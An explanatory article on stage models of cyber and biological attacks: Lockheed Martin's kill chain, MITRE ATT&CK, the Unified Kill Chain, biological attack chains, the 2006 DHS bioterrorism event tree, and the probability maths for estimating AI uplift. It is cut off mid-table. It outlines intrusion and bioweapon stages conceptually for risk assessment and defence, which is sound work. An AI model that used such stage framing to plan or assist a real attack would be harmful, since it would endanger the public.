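# Stage Models of AI-Enabled Cyber and Biological Attacks

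## Attack stages and the cyber kill chain

A stage model describes an attack as a series of steps, called stages, that must all succeed for the attack to do its harm. For example, a thief who wants to use email to steal a company's files must find an employee's address, get a message past the mail filter, get the employee to open it, and copy the files out before anyone notices. Security staff draw up these models, often called chains, to decide where to put their defences. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now use them to ask at which stages an AI system would help an attacker carry out a computer intrusion or a biological attack, and how much that help would change the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The best-known chain comes from computer security.

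Researchers can measure how well an AI system writes a deceptive email or finds a flaw in a program, but they can't attack a real hospital to learn whether AI would have made the difference. A stage model connects the abilities they can test to the harm an attack could cause. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies have mostly left out this connection. The companies test a system for a dangerous ability and add safeguards when the score passes a threshold. Without an estimate of the risk itself, they can't tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

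### The military kill chain and the event tree

The word "chain" comes from the military. United States targeting doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find a suitable target, fix its location, track its movements, target it by choosing a weapon, engage it, and assess the effect. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) explain in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* that the process is called a chain because a deficiency at any one step interrupts all of it. The United States Air Force used the six steps to find gaps in its own reconnaissance and to decide which new systems it needed most.

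Defenders can also model an enemy's attack as a chain of steps. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 2007 US National Research Council study of roadside bombs, which traced the bombers' work from raising money to carrying out the attack so that soldiers and intelligence officers could intervene at every point. That same year, the US Army described terrorist attack planning as a seven-step cycle. The practice is older in computer security. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling* recounts that Meadows divided attacks into stages in 1998 to make them easier to draw.

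Safety engineers developed a similar diagram, the event tree, to study accidents. An event tree starts from one mishap, such as a broken cooling pipe in a power plant, and splits in two at each question about what happens next, such as whether the alarm sounds, the backup pump starts, or the outer building holds. Each path ends in an outcome to which engineers can assign a probability. A stage model is an event tree with most of its branches removed. It starts with an attempted attack, and failure at any stage ends the path, so only an attack that succeeds at every stage leads to harm.

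Cutting the diagram down makes it simpler but leaves out partial successes and retries. An intruder stopped at the last stage may already have read a lot of mail, and one who fails in the middle may try again from there. Murray and colleagues stay close to the engineers' version. They drew their method from a review of risk management in five safety-critical fields, and they describe each type of attack by how often someone starts the sequence, how likely it is to run to its end, and how much damage follows.

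### The seven phases of an intrusion

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin worked for Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer with many secrets to steal. They wrote about what the security trade calls advanced persistent threats: well-funded, trained groups that spend years trying to get into the same organisations. The usual response to intrusions, they complained, rested on two mistakes. It started only after the intruder had got in, and it assumed that a flaw which someone could repair had caused the trouble. Against a group that returns every few months with a new trick, repairing the last flaw achieves little. They proposed instead to study each intrusion as a sequence of seven phases, each of which is a stage in the sense used above:

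1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets, for instance by collecting addresses from conference websites and mailing lists.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs a program for remote control, together with a way of triggering it, into something harmless-looking such as a document.
3. Delivery: the intruder sends the package to the target.
4. Exploitation: the hidden code runs, usually through a flaw in the software and sometimes because a person has been fooled into running it.
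5. Installation: the code places a lasting entry point, a backdoor, on the victim's machine.
6. Command and control: the machine contacts a server that the intruder runs, which gives the intruder direct control from a distance.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what the whole effort was for, most often copying data out, sometimes damaging it, sometimes moving on to other machines in the network.

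The company developed the model from its own cases. Its incident response team found that between 2004 and 2010, intruders most often delivered their payloads through email attachments, websites and USB sticks. In SANS's *Security Intelligence Defining APT Campaigns*, a member of the team credits the method to six years of joint work.

The worked example covers three intrusion attempts from March 2009. On 3 March, five employees received an email about an aerospace conference, with an attachment that exploited a flaw in Adobe's document reader that Adobe had announced but not yet fixed. A second email followed the next day, with a new subject and new recipients but the same sender address, flaw and backdoor. The third, on 23 March, seemed to come from someone else. It promised pictures of celebrities without makeup, came from a new address, and exploited a PowerPoint flaw that neither Microsoft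 nor any defender yet knew about, so defences that look for known flaws could not detect it. But the intruders had sent it through the same network address as the second email, packed it by the same method, and included the same backdoor. The team recognised these reused elements and blocked the message at delivery, ten days before Microsoft acknowledged the flaw. The intruders did not reach the seventh phase in any of the three attempts.

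The case illustrates well how an attack can succeed brilliantly at one stage and still fail because its other stages use methods the defenders already know. It is weaker as evidence because it covers only three failed attempts by one group of intruders against one company. The record also leaves out any intrusions the team never noticed, which are the ones in which the attackers completed the chain.

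The paper's table lists what a defender can do at each phase. Its six columns come from US military doctrine on information operations: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation phase, monitoring software on the computer can detect the attack, a software update denies it, and a feature that stops code from running in the wrong part of memory can disrupt it once it has begun. At delivery, the first means of detection is an alert employee. At the command and control phase, the defender can slow the connection or redirect it, and in the last phase a decoy machine can deceive the intruder. Hutchins and colleagues fill 22 of the table's 42 cells and leave the "destroy" column empty. The table was meant to show a company which cells it could not fill itself, so that it could spend money on those.

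Hutchins and colleagues claim that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". Because an intruder must complete all seven phases and a defender needs to stop only one, they conclude, contrary to the common view in the field, that attackers have no built-in advantage. The claim follows if every phase is necessary, but in practice the mitigation must also work against whatever the intruder does in that phase, and the intruder must not come back. Hutchins and colleagues expected intruders to come back, and their strategy relied on it. Each failed attempt reveals something about the intruder's tools, and a defender who learns from it faster than the intruder can change tools stays ahead. They also advised against relying on a single barrier. In their hypothetical example, defenders block an attempt in December. By March the same intruder has changed the packaging and the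 delivery route, which makes two of the defences useless. By June the defenders have layers of defence in place from weaponization to command and control.

The claim therefore concerns whether defenders or intruders learn faster, and in 2011 both were human. Hutchins and colleagues reasoned that intruders reused their tools because making new ones for every phase would take too many resources. Anything that reduces the resources needed weakens the argument in the defenders' favor, which is one reason AI has renewed discussion of the model.

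### MITRE ATT&CK

Lockheed Martin's chain gives little detail about what happens after the intruder gets in. The most widely used catalogue of that part of an attack is ATT&CK, from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), it began in a laboratory that MITRE had set up on part of its own office network. One team imitated known intruders while another tried to detect them, and both needed a common list of what real intruders do. The first version dates from 2013, and the first public version, released in 2015, had 96 entries under 9 headings.

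MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue groups techniques under tactics. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given moment, and a technique is a way of reaching it. For example, obtaining passwords is a tactic, which MITRE calls Credential Access, and copying them from an operating system's memory is one technique for it. Sub-techniques are more specific versions of techniques, and procedures record how a particular group used them in a documented case. MITRE draws mainly on published reports of real intrusions, so the catalogue records behaviour that someone has detected and described. Strom and colleagues warn against treating it as a checklist.

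MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for October list 14 tactics for Enterprise, the part of the catalogue that covers company networks and cloud services, and Murray and colleagues also use 14. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers hiding from security tools, and Defense Impairment, which covers disabling them (*Updates*, 2026). The 15 tactics are now Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration and Impact. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October keep these 15, with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The same release adds a campaign in which AI assisted a breach of Mexican government systems, as well as techniques that involve AI.

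In April 2026, MITRE split one tactic into two, which did not add an obstacle for intruders. But an analyst who estimates a probability of success for each tactic and multiplies them now has one more number to multiply. Unless the two new probabilities are chosen so that their product equals the old one, the attack will appear harder than it did in March. The number of stages depends on how a model divides an attack, so counting stages is not a valid way to compare two chains of different length.

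The catalogue is hard to treat as a chain for two further reasons. First, one technique can serve several tactics, which Strom and colleagues describe as "tags". Scheduling a task on a computer, for example, can help an intruder both keep access to it and gain higher privileges, so a single action may complete two stages. Second, the tactics follow no set order. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an intruder's goals change during an operation, so the order varies and a single intrusion may not include every tactic. It contrasts the catalogue with Lockheed Martin's ordered phases and recommends using the two to complement each other.

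Analysts use ATT&CK as a vocabulary for building stage models. For each of nine types of cyberattack, Murray and colleagues choose the tactics that the attack requires and estimate the chance that the attacker carries out each one. The analysts' choices turn a list of goals into a chain in which every step must succeed.

### The Unified Kill Chain

In his 2017 master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, Pols tried to combine the two models. Fancy Bear is a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. Pols worked with the Dutch security company Fox-IT, and the resulting model has 18 phases. Packt's *The Unified Kill Chain* lists them in three groups. In Initial Foothold, the intruder gets into a system; in Network Propagation, the intruder spreads through the network; and in Action on Objectives, the intruder does what they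 came to do. *Overview of the attack phases* lists the last seven phases as execution, credential access, lateral movement (taking over further machines), collection, exfiltration, impact and objectives. The objectives phase stands for the attack's strategic purpose, which lies outside the computers.

Many of these names are ATT&CK tactics, to which Pols added a sequence. *The Unified Kill Chain*, a later white paper by Pols, presents the phases in order from the beginning of an attack to its end, though its case studies include attacks that bypass some of them.

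| Model | Number of stages | What counts as a stage | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber kill chain (2011) | 7 | A phase of one intrusion, from research on the target to theft or damage | Fixed; each phase depends on the one before |
| MITRE ATT&CK (public since 2015) | 15 tactics; 14 until April 2026 | A goal that the attacker has during the operation | None; an intrusion may leave tactics out |
| Unified Kill Chain (2017) | 18 | A phase, often an ATT&CK tactic, before or after entry into the network | An expected sequence in three groups; attacks may bypass phases |

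The models differ most in how they treat an intruder who is already inside. The cyber kill chain puts nearly all of the intruder's work from then on (moving between machines, finding valuable files and copying them out) into its seventh phase. ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain spread it over many stages. An analyst who finds that an AI system is good at lateral movement but poor at getting data out undetected can record the two results separately in either of the later models, but would have to combine them into a single score in the original chain.

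### Baseline, bottleneck and uplift

The kill chain was a tool for defenders. To use a chain to assess AI risk, an analyst needs a baseline for comparison, which is the attacker's chances of success without meaningful help from AI. Murray and colleagues estimate their baseline from reports on real attacks, historical cases and the judgement of specialists, one of whom checked each model. The baseline is also an estimate, and any error in it affects every comparison that follows. It will get harder to estimate as more attackers use AI, because fewer will remain who show what attackers can do without it.

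Uplift is the change that AI help brings relative to a baseline. Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Efficacy uplift raises the chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift raises the number of attacks that attackers can launch, and target uplift lets them go after larger, more valuable or better defended victims. A bottleneck is a stage whose low chance of success or high cost limits the whole attack.

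A carpenter who looks for work by letter can illustrate these terms. To win a job, a letter must get a reply, the reply must lead to a visit to measure the kitchen, and the visit must end in a signed contract. Suppose that in an ordinary year, the baseline, the carpenter writes 100 letters, gets 10 replies, makes 5 visits and signs 1 contract. Now a friend offers to help with the paperwork. The friend provides efficacy uplift by writing more persuasive letters, so that 100 letters get 20 replies and, if the later stages go as before, 2 contracts. The friend provides volume uplift by only writing faster, so that 400 letters of the old quality go out and the carpenter can expect 4 contracts. The friend provides target uplift by knowing how to prepare a bid for a hotel, which lets the carpenter compete for work that was out of reach, even if most of the bids fail.

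Replies are the bottleneck here, since only 1 letter in 10 gets one. Half of the replies already lead to a visit, so perfect help at that stage could at most double the number of contracts, while perfect help with getting replies could multiply it by ten. Time can also be a bottleneck. Writing a letter never fails, but if each one takes an evening, the carpenter can write only as many letters as there are free evenings. Saving time at a stage that never fails may then matter more than helping with a stage that often does.

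Murray and colleagues calculate risk from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The stages of an attack are used only to estimate the third factor. If an AI system made attacks cheaper and so doubled the number of attackers, the expected damage would double even if the odds at every stage stayed the same, provided the new attackers were as able as the rest.

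### Independence and order

Analysts who put numbers on a stage model usually make two assumptions. The first is independence, meaning that success at one stage gives no information about success at another. This assumption suits an attack in which different people with different skills handle each stage. It is less suitable when an attacker consults the same AI system from reconnaissance to the final theft. The system's quality affects the attacker's chances at every stage, so early results give some information about later ones.

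The second assumption is that each stage happens once, in a fixed order. Hutchins and colleagues rely on it when they argue that an analyst who detects an intruder at one phase can infer that all earlier phases succeeded and should look for their traces. MITRE does not make this assumption, and Microsoft notes that attackers do not always follow every stage of the kill chain. Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on what happens after a failure. A model that allows one try at each stage underestimates the chance of success for an attacker who can easily return to the failed stage or work on several stages at once.

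## Stage models of biological attacks

Biological attacks also follow a chain of steps, in which the attacker plans the attack, acquires an agent (a disease-causing organism or a toxin), produces enough of it and releases it. Analysts agree on this outline but divide it into stages differently, and they have far fewer real attacks to check their divisions against than computer security staff do.

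### Four versions of the chain

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a stage model to choose its questions. The benchmark, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry that serve as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge. Its biological model begins with ideation, which means actively planning an attack. The attacker then repeats the design, build, test and learn cycle common in biotechnology, revising the design after each test, until the release.

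The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review that a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, has a straight line of five steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, drew on earlier chains, including the WMDP one, and arrived at six. The longest of the four comes from researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, use eight steps for chemical and biological weapons. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

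| Chain | Steps | Order | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Ideation; design, build, test, learn; then release | A loop between ideation and release | Choosing exam questions |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Planning; acquisition; building and testing; production and formulation; release or delivery | A line | Describing the risk to governments |
| Frontier Model Forum | Ideation; design; acquisition; build; release; amplify | A line | Sorting tests of what an AI system knows |
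| Gupta and colleagues | Domain selection; agent selection; target selection; resource acquisition; production; weaponization; deployment; personal protection and circumvention of defences | A line, though the last step accompanies others | Scoring written attack plans |

The eight-step chain by Gupta and colleagues begins with choosing the type of weapon, the agent and the target. Almost any attacker can make these choices, though some may choose badly. In their experiment, Gupta and colleagues gave participants all three answers and asked them to plan the remaining five steps. The *International AI Safety Report* has a five-step chain with a single planning step at the start. An AI system that helped only with choosing and planning would therefore help at three of eight steps on the first chain and one of five on the second.

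Li and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both list design as a step, but the other two lists have no step of that name. An attacker who uses an organism as it occurs in nature has nothing to design, so an analyst who multiplies in a low probability for design will underestimate that attacker's chances. The eight-step chain, by contrast, gives an analyst no obvious place to account for AI systems becoming much better at biological design.

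The Forum's last step, amplify, covers ways to enlarge the effects of an attack, such as a messaging campaign that increases its social impact but not its physical impact. An attack can do great harm without this step, so including it in a chain whose stages must all succeed would understate the attacker's chance of success. It fits better in the estimate of damage, which Murray and colleagues keep separate from the chance of success in their cyber models. Gupta and colleagues mention post-attack messaging as a possible addition but leave it out.

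The last step in their own list, in which attackers protect themselves and avoid detection, applies throughout the production and deployment of the weapon, so it is a condition on the other steps. The scoring reflects this better than the list does, because one panel of specialists judges the science of each step and another estimates the chance that security forces would end the plot there. The other three lists have no separate entry for being caught, so an analyst who assigned probabilities to their steps could easily leave out that risk.

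In the WMDP biological chain, a failed test sends the attacker back to the design, so the chance of ever reaching release depends on how many rounds the attacker has the time and money for. For cyberattacks, Li and colleagues instead use four stages in a row: reconnaissance, weaponization, exploitation and post-exploitation. If the attacker gets only one try at each stage of such a sequence, the first failure ends the attempt.

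Most of these differences are harmless as long as each chain is used for its original purpose. Li and colleagues and the Forum use theirs to sort test questions, which works even if some categories are optional or overlap. A chain used to multiply probabilities, such as Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson's simple model of biological risk, can't have optional or overlapping stages. Li and colleagues argue that a system that scores low on their questions probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

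Gupta and colleagues avoid multiplying the step scores by having their experts also judge the plan as a whole. The experts estimate how likely the plan is to end in the release of the agent, and how likely it is to cause the at least 100 casualties that the scenario calls for. The steps also vary with the weapon. The radiological chain has no weaponization step, and the nuclear chain includes a step for crossing an international border.

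### Physical work and tacit knowledge

Computer intruders use software, which can be copied at no cost. Li and colleagues point out that finding a flaw in a valuable target and writing code to exploit it may take years, but once someone has packaged that code, it spreads widely. People who could not have written it can then use it, so one expert's success at a stage makes many other attackers more likely to succeed at the same stage.

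Laboratory work spreads more slowly. It needs materials, equipment, space and people who have done it before. Philosophers and sociologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that people have but cannot fully write down. For example, a cook who follows a bread recipe exactly may still get a flat loaf because the dough was too dry, which an experienced baker would have felt at once.

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, focuses on tacit knowledge in state weapons programmes and terrorist groups. It argues that outsiders overrate materials and published instructions and underrate experience and the conditions in which people pass it on, such as stable teams and managers who let staff talk to one another. When the Soviet Union moved production of one weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff had the written procedures but still needed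 years and the help of specialists from the older plants. If production was that hard for a state with both documents and experienced staff, a small group with only documents would probably have a low conditional stage probability for production. By this argument, information is what attackers lack least, so testing whether an AI system can supply it for a stage does not measure whether they can overcome the larger obstacles.

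The argument does not establish how much tacit knowledge an AI system can pass on. A novice who describes a failed step and gets a sensible diagnosis has received some of the help a senior colleague would give, so the Frontier Model Forum wants tests to cover the tacit knowledge needed for troubleshooting. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* goes further, suggesting that partial automation of research and the spread of AI tools may diffuse some of the specialised knowledge and laboratory skills that attackers used to lack, though it adds that laboratory evaluations may not capture the full complexity of real weapons development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats the real-world risk as uncertain, because production faces material barriers and because uplift studies, which compare people with and without AI help, are difficult to run.

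The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) raises the concern that AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) combined with specialised biological software may have capabilities that testers would miss if they examined either one alone.

MITRE and Lockheed Martin built their models from records of real intrusions, but no comparable records exist for biological attacks. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008) notes that biological attacks have been so rare that analysts have little data to draw on. Failures are even harder to count than successes. An email filter keeps a copy of a malicious message it blocks, but a person who plans a biological attack and gives up at the acquisition stage may never be discovered. Without a count of failures, analysts cannot calculate what share of attempts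 passes a given stage.

Researchers also cannot fill the gap by running test biological attacks. They can let an AI system attempt a whole intrusion in a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and record where it stops. No one can responsibly do the same with a biological weapon, so researchers test the stages separately, with substitutes. Li and colleagues ask about topics close to the dangerous ones, and Gupta and colleagues have experts grade plans that nobody carries out.

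### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a private group that tried to take a biological attack from planning to release. It had thousands of members, plenty of money and several trained scientists. Starting in 1990, it released biological material in and around Tokyo several times, but investigators have not traced any deaths to these releases. In March 1995 the sect attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon and killed at least 13 people.

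The group got past the planning stage, choosing agents and targets, and kept trying for years. It failed at acquisition in at least one attempt. Scientists who later examined a sample from a 1993 release found a harmless strain. The evidence doesn't show whether the group's earlier attempts with a toxin failed at acquisition or at production. The group also had trouble with release, because its spraying equipment did not work as intended.

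Aum reached the release stage with material that could not have the effect its leaders wanted. In a biological attack, a group can fail at an early stage, not notice, and carry on to the end. An intruder who has reached one phase of the cyber kill chain has usually completed the earlier ones, because a backdoor that was never installed can't contact its server. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 study at the Center for a New American Security, concluded that the sect's strict hierarchy helped its leaders start and fund the weapons work but distorted how members judged the work's progress. Of the four chains in the table, only the WMDP chain and the one in the *International AI Safety Report* include testing, which should have exposed the problem.

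One sect in the 1990s is too small a sample to estimate the probability of any stage, but the case shows how such failures can go unrecorded. Neighbours complained of a foul smell during the 1993 release, but the authorities did not identify the cause at the time. The biological programme came to light only after the subway attack led the police to search the sect's premises.

### The 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

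Because there were so few cases to count, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) turned to expert judgement. A 2004 presidential directive had ordered regular assessments of the biological threat, and DHS completed the first in January 2006 and published it that October, according to the National Academies, the American scientific body that later reviewed it. DHS took its method from studies of nuclear reactor safety, the field where event trees originated.

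The tree had 17 stages in six phases: selection of agent, target and means of dissemination; acquisition; production and processing; transport and storage; attack; and response. DHS used "stage" in a broader sense than in the chains above. A few stages were pass or fail, such as whether the authorities stopped the plot during transport. Others were choices among options, such as 8 types of target or 28 agents, and analysts assigned a probability to each option.

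DHS's 2006 assessment let the probability at each stage depend on what had happened at earlier ones, which is more realistic than assuming independence but requires many more estimates. According to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter in the National Research Council's 2008 review "A Call for Change", each agent could in theory have as many as 350 million paths, built from at least 5,448 distinct probabilities. Specialists had to estimate these probabilities by judgement. Many paths ended early, so the finished trees ranged from 1,184 scenarios for one agent to 192,928 for another.

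A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and a death toll in the tens of thousands. With 20,000 deaths, the expected toll is 0.000002 deaths. DHS added up these expected tolls for each agent and ranked the agents by the totals. It then divided the totals by an unpublished constant so that the average risks of the 28 agents summed to 1. The committee objected that this hid the size of the risk. If the United States cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, the published numbers would not change.

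The committee also found a mistake in the treatment of repeated attacks. If a terrorist who has succeeded once has a 90 percent chance of succeeding in each further attack, and stops after the first failure, the expected number of successful attacks is 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10. DHS's formula gave 1.25, and the formula that replaced it gave 91. The committee doubted the assumption behind all three results that the chance of success stays constant, since the authorities would change their defences after the first attack and every probability in the tree would have to change too. In a technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) replied that only one of the alleged errors in the assessment was real, that it had not affected the results, and that the department had since corrected it.

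The committee also disputed how finely the chain was divided. Five of the 17 stages split up production and processing, which the committee called a somewhat artificial division. It recommended merging stages and dropping two of them, the frequency of attacks and the potential for repeats. But it conceded that the detail might match the steps that the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center look for when they evaluate a plot, so stages that add nothing to the risk estimate could still be useful to investigators.

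### Choices modelled as chance events

The committee's main objection was that the event tree treated an attacker's choices as chance events. This method suits a reactor, whose parts fail by chance, but a terrorist chooses a target and an agent with a purpose and can change the choice after seeing the defences. DHS had asked specialists how likely each choice was and entered their estimates into the tree. The committee held that these probabilities should come from an analysis of the attacker's aims and options.

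For example, specialists might judge that a burglar has a 90% chance of trying the front door, where 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, and a 10% chance of trying the back window, where 1 in 5 succeeds. An event tree then gives a risk of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. Making the front door impregnable lowers this figure to 2%, which seems worth the money. But a burglar who has inspected the house will choose the window, so the risk from that burglar is 20% both before and after the door is replaced.

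Parnell and colleagues, who had all sat on the committee, compared the method with a forecast of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as the target and of aircraft as the weapon, and multiplying them would have made the risk look negligible. This comparison relies partly on hindsight, because an unlikely event can happen without proving the estimate wrong. Another of the committee's arguments does not rely on hindsight. If scientists discovered that an agent was far more deadly than previously thought, the expected deaths in the DHS model would rise, but the specialists' estimate of the probability that a terrorist would pick that agent would not change.

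Another chapter of the review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, proposed three alternatives to event trees. The first was a decision tree, which still leaves some events to chance but has the attacker choose the branch with the highest expected damage. The second was an optimisation model with three steps: the government invests in defences that everyone can see, the attacker studies them and picks the best remaining attack, and the government uses the defences it has already bought to limit the harm. The third was based on game theory. The committee wanted DHS to try these alongside event trees and acknowledged that none of them might be enough alone.

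DHS disputed the premise, saying that its intelligence analysts had discussed the terrorists' objectives and reasoning before giving their probabilities, so the numbers already reflected an intelligent adversary. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had agreed at a 2007 meeting that this was possible. DHS also thought the proposed attacker was too clever. A biological attack has many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and even the US government, after years of work on computer models, could not always predict the consequences. A realistic model would require data on which results the terrorists expected, which no one had. DHS added that a simpler analysis, run in parallel, had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of its priorities.

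In principle, the reply answers the charge that DHS had ignored the adversary's intelligence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was less persuaded, writing that the department's process took little account of what is known about adversaries' intent and capability. Even good judgements about intent describe attackers at the time of the interview. They don't change when the defences do, although the assessment was meant to help the government decide how to change those defences. The attacker in the committee's alternatives does respond to the defences, but may know more than any real attacker. The committee openly accepted this limitation because it thought a defender ought to prepare for the worst attack. DHS later announced that it would incorporate all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in future assessments.

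AI assistance weakens one premise of DHS's case, that attackers could not tell which early choices would lead to the worst result. An attacker with a competent AI adviser could compare routes before committing to one, and would come closer to the well-informed adversary in the committee's models. The attacker might also abandon the customary route for one that AI has made easier. An analyst who measures uplift only along the customary route would then record no change in risk.

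## How stage probabilities combine into a whole-attack probability

After dividing an attack into stages and judging how likely each one is to succeed, an analyst calculates the whole-attack probability mostly by multiplication. Most mistakes come from using the wrong numbers.

### The chain rule

Suppose 100 groups try to steal files from a company. Each needs a way into the network and a way to get the files out unnoticed. Of the 100 groups, 40 get in, 20 have a way out that would work, and 10 have both, so the whole-attack probability is 10 percent. An analyst can also reach it one stage at a time. Forty in 100 groups get in, and 10 of those 40 have a way out:

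0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

The second number is a conditional stage probability, the chance that a stage succeeds given that the earlier ones have. Probability theory defines the chance of B given A as the chance of both divided by the chance of A. Multiplying both sides by the chance of A gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). The same step, with "A and B" treated as a single event, brings in a third stage, and repeating it covers any number:

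P(attack) = P(s1) × P(s2 given s1) × P(s3 given s1 and s2) × ... × P(sn given all the others)

This is the chain rule of probability. It follows from the definition of conditional probability alone, so it holds whether or not the stages are independent.

Multiplying stage probabilities does not require a time order either. The analyst could start with the 20 groups that have a way out, half of which also get in, which gives 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. An analyst can therefore begin with whichever stage has the best data, provided that each new probability is conditional on the stages already counted. *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems* (2018) applies similar mathematics to disasters and to diseases such as cancer. It includes failures that need several independent events in any order, and the formula for these failures does not depend on the order.

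Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply the chain rule to cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which proposes common danger thresholds across AI companies. They point out that the rule needs no Markov assumption, which would make the chance at each stage depend only on the stage immediately before. The condition "given all the others" allows for an intruder whose choice of a poorly monitored company at the first stage may help at the last.

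### Multiplying separate probabilities

If the stages are independent, P(s2 given s1) equals P(s2), and the chain rule becomes a product of separate stage probabilities. Assuming independence in the example gives 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08, which is too low. The groups that got in were more likely than the others to have a way out, perhaps because both take skill. The product is too high if success at one stage makes success at another less likely, for instance because a group that spends its money on getting in has none left for getting out.

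Stages that are independent for each attacker may not be independent across a group with mixed skill. Suppose 100 attackers face two stages. Twenty are experts who pass each stage 90 percent of the time, and 80 are novices who pass each stage 10 percent of the time. On average, 26 attackers pass the first stage (18 experts and 8 novices), and 17 pass both, nearly all of them experts. An analyst who tests all 100 on each stage separately would find a 26 percent pass rate for both and multiply the two to get 6.8 percent instead of 17 percent. The analyst should have used the second-stage pass rate among attackers who passed the first, which is 17 in 26, or 65 percent, because most of them are experts.

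Evaluators can easily make this mistake when they test single stages. If they give every volunteer the finished results of the earlier stages and then test the next one, they measure the 26 percent, because the volunteers include people who would never have completed the earlier stages unaided. Anterola and colleagues correctly define their probabilities as conditional on all earlier stages, but they acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages and does not distinguish attackers by capability. Their formula is exact, but the numbers they enter, which they describe as their own illustrative assumptions, only approximate the conditional probabilities it requires.

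### Alternative routes

The chain rule applies when every stage must succeed, a condition risk analysts call an AND rule. Attackers often have several ways to complete a stage, and the right rule for that stage depends on how many ways they try.

An OR rule applies when an attacker tries every route and needs only one to work. The attacker fails only if every route fails, so for two routes with success probabilities p1 and p2, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2). Anterola and colleagues use this rule for entry into a network, where an intruder may either deceive an employee or exploit a flaw in the software. The formula assumes that the failures are independent. A company that guards one route well probably guards the other well too, and then the true chance of success is lower than the formula gives.

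A CHOICE rule applies when an attacker commits to one route. If the analyst knows only how often attackers take each route, the whole-attack probability is the average of the routes' success probabilities, weighted by how often each is taken. If attackers know which route is most likely to succeed and take it, the whole-attack probability is that route's success probability. DHS and the committee that reviewed its bioterrorism assessment disagreed about which case describes terrorists.

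With invented chances of 0.3 and 0.2, the rules give very different answers:

| Rule | What the attacker does | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Must complete both (independent) | 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.06 |
| CHOICE, by chance | Picks one, each half the time | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.25 |
| CHOICE, informed | Picks the better one | the larger of 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.30 |
| OR | Tries both and needs one | 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.44 |

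The rule also affects the estimate of uplift. Suppose an AI system raises the weaker route's probability of success from 0.2 to 0.6. The informed attacker switches to that route, which doubles their chance of success from 0.30 to 0.60. For an attacker who tries both routes, the chance rises by a factor of 1.6, from 0.44 to 0.72, because the first route already succeeded some of the time.

When routes share a stage, the analyst should apply the OR rule to the separate stages before multiplying by the shared one. Suppose an intruder has two ways into a network, each with a chance of 0.4, and both lead to the same final stage, which succeeds half the time. The chance that the attack succeeds is (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.32. Treating the two as complete routes with a chance of 0.2 each gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, which is too high because the intruder faces the final stage only once.

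When every route has a small chance, adding the chances is nearly right. Routes with chances of 2 and 3 percent give 4.94 percent by the OR rule and 5 percent by addition. According to *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems*, many models of cancer rely on this approximation, sometimes implicitly. Leaving routes out is a more serious error. Discussing biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues note that a product that uses only AND rules is a lower bound wherever an attacker can substitute one route for another.

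### A seven-stage example

The table illustrates the effect of AI help with invented conditional probabilities for seven stages, the same number as in the cyber kill chain. In the third column, an AI system halves the attacker's chance of failing at each stage, so a 0.5 chance of success becomes 0.75 and a 0.9 chance becomes 0.95.

| Stage | Baseline | With failure halved | Gain | Largest possible gain (1/p) | Share of the credit |
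|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | × 1.06 | × 1.11 | 3.4% |
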